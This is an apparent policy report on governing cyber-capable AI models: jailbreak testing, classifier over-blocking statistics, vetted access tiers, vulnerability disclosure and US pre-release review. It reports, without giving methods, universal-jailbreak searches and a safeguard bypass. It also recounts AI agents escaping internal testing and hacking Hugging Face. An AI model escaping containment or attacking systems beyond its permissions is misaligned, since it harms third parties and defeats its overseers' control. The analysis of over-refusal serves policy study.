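In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. An outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards weren't there. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. To help, it keeps all traffic on the two models for 30 days, which some business customers may dislike. Anthropic says a reported bypass led to the government's order three days after the launch.

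### How many honest users a classifier blocks

Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected this to happen less often as testing continued. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that some users had already complained that earlier safety filters blocked too much.

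According to the announcement, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and the announcement doesn't give the split, so it can't be read as a rate of over-blocking. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a classifier that is very accurate on each request can still interrupt a noticeable share of long sessions. For example, if a hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged one honest request in 1,000, about 4.9% of honest sessions with 50 requests would have at least one false alarm.

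How many of the blocked requests are malicious depends heavily on how common malicious requests are in the first place. Call the malicious share of all requests p, the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches d, and the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags f. The malicious share of everything it blocks is then:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are malicious. The table compares this case with two others, all using invented numbers and a classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests.

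| Malicious requests | False-alarm rate | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest blocks per malicious block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | About 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | About 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | About 1 |

Even with a tenth as many false alarms, a classifier blocks about eleven honest requests for every malicious one. The ratio improves more when malicious requests are common, so a provider benefits from running its strictest classifier only on traffic that already looks suspicious.

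At a ratio of 105 to 1, the classifier is still worth having if stopping one malicious request prevents more than 105 times the harm that one false alarm causes. That could easily be true of an attack on a hospital, but it is less obviously true of a student's half-finished exploit for a class exercise. Anthropic reduces the harm of each false alarm by handing flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer from a good model.

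False alarms affect some users much more than others, although the examples spread them evenly over all honest requests. Somebody who writes marketing copy with Fable 5 may never see the notice, while a biologist could see it on most working questions and a security engineer several times a day. Biologists and security engineers are also among the people for whom the strongest model is most valuable, and Anthropic planned to lift the relevant safeguards for some of them.

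## Restricting access to vetted users and withholding findings

A developer has to verify that an applicant is a biologist or security engineer before lifting a safeguard for them. It also has to monitor what approved users do afterwards.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page revised in October 2026, describes one such procedure. If the hospital applies, the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital gives its legal name, address and business registration number, describes what its security team does, and chooses one of three tiers.

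| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

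The hospital would probably need only the first tier, and its programmer might not need any tier, because anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code and patch known issues. So the scheme does little about requests to list the flaws in some code, which the programmer and the intruder both make. It matters at the next step, when somebody wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

Higher tiers require more evidence. A firm that tests clients' defences by attacking them can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly recorded flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Organisations in this tier must also attest that they carry out background checks and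 control the devices their staff use. Anthropic and the US government review each Specialized Access application together.

After approval, an administrator assigns access to particular people. Anthropic normally retains data on their activity to look for misuse. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its users lose access until it is back under the limit. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, stay forbidden in every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees violations. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards are the same for an approved security engineer as for any other user.

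### Banks and drug developers

Clark's name for this kind of check, "know your customer", comes from banking. A bank must identify its customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, understand what the account is for, and watch for transactions that don't fit. On the podcast Clark suggested that similar requirements could let large firms such as drug developers use the most powerful biology models. He said he didn't know whether AI rules would look exactly like banking rules, but that they would probably borrow some ideas (The Transcript Desk).

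AI developers vet users in much the same way that banks check customers, but banks do so because the law requires it. Government examiners inspect banks' work, and banks must report suspected crimes. AI developers wrote most of their own rules and can change them. A bank can also sometimes freeze or recover stolen money, while a developer can't take back an exploit it has already supplied. Vetting AI users is also likely to have a side effect already seen in banking. Banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them cost more than their business was worth. An AI company might turn away a small foreign security firm for the same reason.

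OpenAI already runs something close to Clark's example with GPT-Rosalind, its models for life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug developers Amgen and Moderna among the company's customers. At launch, only qualified business customers in the United States could use the models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. In June OpenAI opened them to eligible organisations worldwide, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

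OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research has different safeguards and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Academic laboratories at American universities apply through a separate route. Approved organisations may not give outsiders access through their own products.

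A second programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the organisation's mission, and a named person must oversee insider risk. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

A large drug company can easily meet these terms because it already has compliance staff and background checks. Drug developers are also fairly few and well known. The scheme therefore suits drug development better than it would computer security, where a hobbyist with no employer may find a serious flaw.

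### What Project Glasswing found, and what got repaired

Anthropic's first vetted programme for its strongest cyber model was much narrower than its present one. Project Glasswing opened on 7 April 2026 to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to scan their own and open-source code and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

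On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, the company announced that existing members would move into the Specialized Access tier.

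In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Repairs are better documented for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, because Anthropic publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures into a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

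| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

False alarms probably explain few of the missing patches for flaws that experts checked, since outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without that check, so a larger share of those may be false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, and maintainers have had little time to patch the most recently reported flaws. Even so, the models found flaws much faster than people repaired them. The models had produced 37,966 candidates in all, so many more were waiting. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

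Companies patched their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Keeping a model from attackers gives defenders more time, but the volunteers need more help with patches at least as much as they need a stronger model to find more flaws.

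### OpenAI's larger programme

OpenAI started with many more users. In April it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks instead of case-by-case choices.

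In August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training in security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each one completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together:

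- GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards completed 1.5%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red completed 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to train another model to serve the users it trusted most. But the test covers only advanced requests, and Blue may help a lot with the everyday work it is meant for.

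OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which they reported to Google, and over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. These results show what the model can do when experts use it, but they don't measure how much vetted outsiders have fixed. In September OpenAI planned to release its next model, Astra, broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

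### Who gets left out, and who gains

Anthropic's own estimate of need is the best evidence that its early programme was too small. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Individuals can now get Defense Access by proving their identity, but they can't apply for Red Team Access without an organisation, even if they are skilled at writing exploits. OpenAI lets individuals apply for both of its Daybreak tiers.

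Foreign allies have a different worry, which is that they will be denied access or lose it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that governments and companies increasingly treat access to frontier models as a national security question, which leaves the decisions to a small group. Its claim that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States is too strong for Glasswing, since SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But RUSI is right that this access is fragile, since the American order of 12 June showed that allies could lose a model overnight. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards home-grown models and open-weight ones, many of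 which are Chinese.

Approved companies may also gain a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets the developers both restrict dangerous abilities and charge for them. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, while most of their smaller competitors had to wait.

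Supporters of restricted access usually reply that some users must get the model first if releasing it to everyone is too dangerous, and that a repair to Firefox protects people who never had access. This is a good defence of giving the model to Mozilla, but a weaker defence of giving it to a vendor that uses it to improve a product it sells. Anthropic requires separate approval for customer work and hasn't yet accepted applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. This limits resale, but an approved vendor can still learn things its competitors can't.

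### Stolen accounts and misbehaving agents

An intruder who can't pass the checks might steal the account of someone who did. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which are much harder to steal than passwords. Anthropic requires customers in its first tier to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will stop accepting API keys in that tier.

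Vetting is weaker against an approved employee who misuses the model, or a foreign intelligence service that sets up a front company. A spy agency could register a firm, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Retained data gives the developer its best chance of detecting either threat, but some organisations are exempt from data retention when they use the programme internally.

Vetting users also does not prevent misaligned behavior by the model. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards pose risks of misalignment as well as misuse, and advises customers to run them in isolated environments. In one recent case, OpenAI's own tools hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI was still investigating how in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

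### Who should be the gatekeeper?

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic's October rules cover the criteria fairly well. They are weaker on recourse, because a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but Anthropic decides again.

A government gatekeeper could be more accountable, depending on its rules. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which publishes officials' powers to evaluate models. It also worries about companies' independence, because a developer that negotiates access alone has little leverage against a government that can punish it. RUSI therefore favours an industry-wide standard. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do such work. A body with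 published criteria and an appeals process would be slower than a two-day review by one company, but the delay seems acceptable for the higher tiers, where reviews already take weeks.

### When the secret is a finding

Vetting controls who uses a model, but a finding, such as the location of a software flaw or a method for breaking a cipher, can be dangerous on its own. It may be short enough to email, and anyone who receives it can use it without access to the model.

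Security researchers typically report a software flaw privately to the maintainer and publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The maintainer is supposed to work on a repair in the meantime. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it releases the details. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and nobody can work out the flaw from it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

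A weak cipher is harder to handle because many organisations have to replace it. In July Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them posed little immediate risk.

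The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is already moving to new algorithms and needs to know which are sound (quoted in Willison, 2026). Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anybody can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to verify, and even a machine-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. When a company withholds a result, only the people it chooses can check it.

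### The December dispute over cryptography

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted the companies to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request by then.

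VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told officials about faster-than-expected progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken modern encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but said they were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

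*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, opposed slowing the research. It favored careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this argument, since the two companies had found the weaknesses separately. Ordinary software flaws offer a smaller example. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, an outside review of the disclosure figures, found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

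The agency still has a reasonable case for its request. If foreign laboratories are some months behind, stealing the work could be their quickest route to an attack, and a smaller team has fewer people to spy on. But a pause would also stop the leading companies from testing the replacement ciphers, and designers want to know about weaknesses like the one in HAWK before anyone relies on a scheme. Restricting the details of an attack seems easier to justify than stopping the search for other attacks.

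### Earlier secrecy rules for research

The NSA made a similar request around 1980, when it worried that academic cryptographers would publish work that helped foreign governments. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his patent applications in 1978.

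An AI company may find it harder to refuse than a professor did, because it may want government contracts and has seen what an export order can do. A government can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily, as RUSI remarks about early access to models.

Nuclear research has much stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect a legal challenge because a ban on publication is a "prior restraint" on speech. American courts allow one only when publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They might allow a ban on publishing a working attack on the encryption that banks use, but probably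 not a ban on whole areas of mathematics.

Physicists began keeping secrets before the Act existed. In 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. The secret lasted partly because German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Even with the right answer, Germany would have needed reactors and factories to build a bomb, whereas someone with a practical attack on a cipher might need only computing time.

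### Withholding a discovery while selling the model

In December the companies could restrict the findings fairly easily because they had not released the models that produced them. If they sold equally capable models, a customer could ask the same question, and whether the findings stayed secret would depend on how hard they were to reproduce.

Many software flaws aren't very hard to find with a capable AI model. The search that found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Once such a model is on general sale, withholding the details of a flaw offers only brief protection, and the maintainer needs to use that time to finish the patch. Withholding might be safer for an attack on a cipher if finding it takes expert guidance, or so much computing power that a provider could notice a customer using it.

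A company could instead make the model it sells refuse this kind of work, as the two companies are trying to do. A reliable block would let a company sell the model and keep the discovery. It would also hinder cryptographers who test new ciphers, largely by trying to break them. They would need their own vetted access, and Anthropic's published tiers do not mention cryptanalysis.

Such a block helps only until someone else has a comparable model without one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A company that withholds an attack on a cipher should therefore plan for it to stay secret for only months, though banks and governments may need years to replace the cipher.

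## Government testing and approval before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided for themselves which customers to trust and which findings to withhold. Since June 2026, the US government has also wanted to examine their strongest models before customers get them. Early testing can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still keep the model off the market, but someone then has to decide how to respond.

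### What a test can decide

Testers can check for a dangerous capability by switching off a model's safeguards and giving it hard tasks. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra met this threshold, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

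Success on such a test is stronger evidence than failure, since a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, fell short of the Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but didn't produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI limited this conclusion to the conditions it had tested.

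Testers check whether safeguards hold by leaving them on and trying to get past them. Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A longer search makes an easy bypass less likely to remain, but it can't prove that none exists. Outside testers had searched Fable 5 at length and found no universal jailbreak before a reported bypass led to the government's order against the model.

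The developer or the government must then choose whether to release the model, delay it, or limit the release to some users or abilities. Test scores alone can't settle this, because the value of a delay also depends on outside circumstances. A month's delay protects hardly anyone if a rival already sells a model that is just as good at finding flaws, but it could protect many people if maintainers need that month to finish patching widely used software.

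Tests before release can't measure a model's economic value. A tester can count the bugs a model fixes, but the value of those fixes depends on whose software it is, how much work the model saves and what the customer would otherwise have used. A limited release provides some evidence. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview partly to learn whether legitimate users could do their normal work with the safeguards on. But the few partners selected for a limited release are unlikely to include users such as a hospital programmer.

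### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of President Trump's 2 June order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and design a voluntary framework for developers. The text in the Federal Register assigns these roles:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, share responsibility for the tests and the framework.
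- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and others.
- The Commerce Department, whose standards institute contains CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The threshold for a "covered frontier model" is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall below it.

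A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so if the partners then have the model to themselves for a few weeks, the public could wait much longer than a month.

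The order gives no one the power to fail a model. It sets no standard for release and no penalty for a developer that declines to participate or ignores the government's concerns. Section 3 also disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That disclaimer only prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. It also provides that the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought officials had imposed a licence anyway would have to sue under another law.

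The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money. The government would also store sensitive details of the most capable models in federal systems, which hackers could target. The standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models for testing before and after release.

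The government is also a customer for these models. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Intelligence services may want some of the same abilities that alarm testers.

To address the backlog of unrepaired software flaws, the order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit's court filing, the White House named none of the participating companies. The filing adds that GOLD EAGLE's information sharing appears to depend on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.

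### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

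OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, a milder description than "government-approved". It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

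The preview covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, a fast and cheap model, so customers who wanted an inexpensive model for routine work had to wait along with those who wanted the strongest one. The wait had some justification, since OpenAI reported that all three models got much better at exploiting flaws when they had more time to reason.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light for broad release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

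OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He didn't say what they were. He supported government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

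The thirteen-day delay was short but expensive for a company whose models may stay ahead for only a few months. Outsiders cannot judge whether it improved security, because neither side has explained what the tests found or what OpenAI changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in tests on AISI's hardened network, which suggests that the most serious fears about autonomous attacks were premature for this model. However, officials did not have that result in June, and a model can help a human attacker without being able to complete an attack alone.

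### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline but would not say what it contained. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official acknowledged the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials showed it to invited companies the next day.

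Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
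- Officials from across the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

The following day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Until they do so, a developer can avoid this review by publishing its model's weights.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished version makes sense because late changes can alter a model's behaviour, but it comes too late to address dangers that arise during development. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from internal testing, and a review in the last month before launch could not have prevented that escape.

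The framework also had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they worked largely from memory. One person told Axios that officials' definition of a covered model amounts to telling developers they know when they are making one.

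Keeping the framework secret may undermine its purpose. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies that officials didn't brief might decline to join because they know too little about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

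There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials. Neither reason applies to the procedure, so the government could publish its timetable and appeals process, as an exam board can, without revealing the tests.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis, but not the classified tests and thresholds. It sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, as reported in The Information's *Trump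 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Is this licensing?

The United States does not formally require anyone to get a licence before releasing an AI model, but critics argue that developers now need one in practice.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted that the June order would create involuntary licensing, and saw the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation. The essay's sharper complaint is that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and that even the administration didn't seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

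In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market. Conner sees this as an implicit threat to every other developer, and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when companies have seen what may follow a refusal. The Center is a liberal think tank, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

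The administration replies that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies choose when to release their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The order against Anthropic came under export law rather than the June framework, so one can read the two events as separate.

The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-5.6. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and called the limited preview "bad news". The company changed its plans at the government's request, waited for further tests and launched once officials were satisfied, which is how a licence works, regardless of what the White House calls it. It is harder to know whether the same has happened with later models, because only one case is well documented and the framework is unpublished.

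If government testing and approval before release is a licensing system, it lacks the features that usually make licensing tolerable. The threshold for new models is secret, the definition is vague, and developers must deal with a group of officials with no single office in charge. Applicants for an export licence, by contrast, can look up the control list, learn the reasons for control and apply to a named agency.

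### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Broad discretion also lets officials favour some companies over others. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other, or holding back one company's model while letting through a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. For a real example, he cites the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which began in February.

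Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department held that it should be able to use a model for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. It moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work, and Anthropic fought the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

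The government's argument about contracts is reasonable in itself, since a defence ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. But the designation also affects what other companies can buy, and it gives Anthropic grounds to suspect that a later decision about its models might not be purely about security.

The events of June fit that suspicion only partly. OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon, and the White House still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. But officials gave Anthropic an order, not just a request. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic's models were already on sale, which left less time for persuasion. If the criteria were public, outsiders could check whether officials had applied them evenly, and a fair decision would be less likely to look like a grudge.

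### Outside testers

Anthropic has supported more government testing, including a permanent CAISI. After the June order, the company promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to work more closely with the US government on testing before release. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious one bypass was.

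Governments still need a developer's agreement to test a model under a voluntary system. In September, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the British government, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. It is unclear whether American policy influenced the decision. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

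Independent testers can be more open than the government has been. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. The public therefore had two detailed accounts within about six weeks of the incident, though only because OpenAI chose to give the investigators access.

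A law could require developers to give outside testers access to their models and could protect the testers' right to publish their findings. Such a law would still not specify who acts on a bad result. A tester such as METR can warn that a model is dangerous, but only the developer or a government can keep it off the market.

### Proposals for a statute

Conner wants Congress to grant the government a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits would apply whichever law the government relied on, and would protect open-weight models too. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

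A statute would also strengthen the government's position in court. American judges expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic and political importance, although they often defer to the president on national security. Developers might raise free-speech objections, since some courts have treated computer code as speech. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive such challenges than an informal request, though the request might never reach court.

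Members of Congress had introduced two relevant bills by August, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security apparatus (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Conner describes both bills as early attempts at some of the safeguards he wants.

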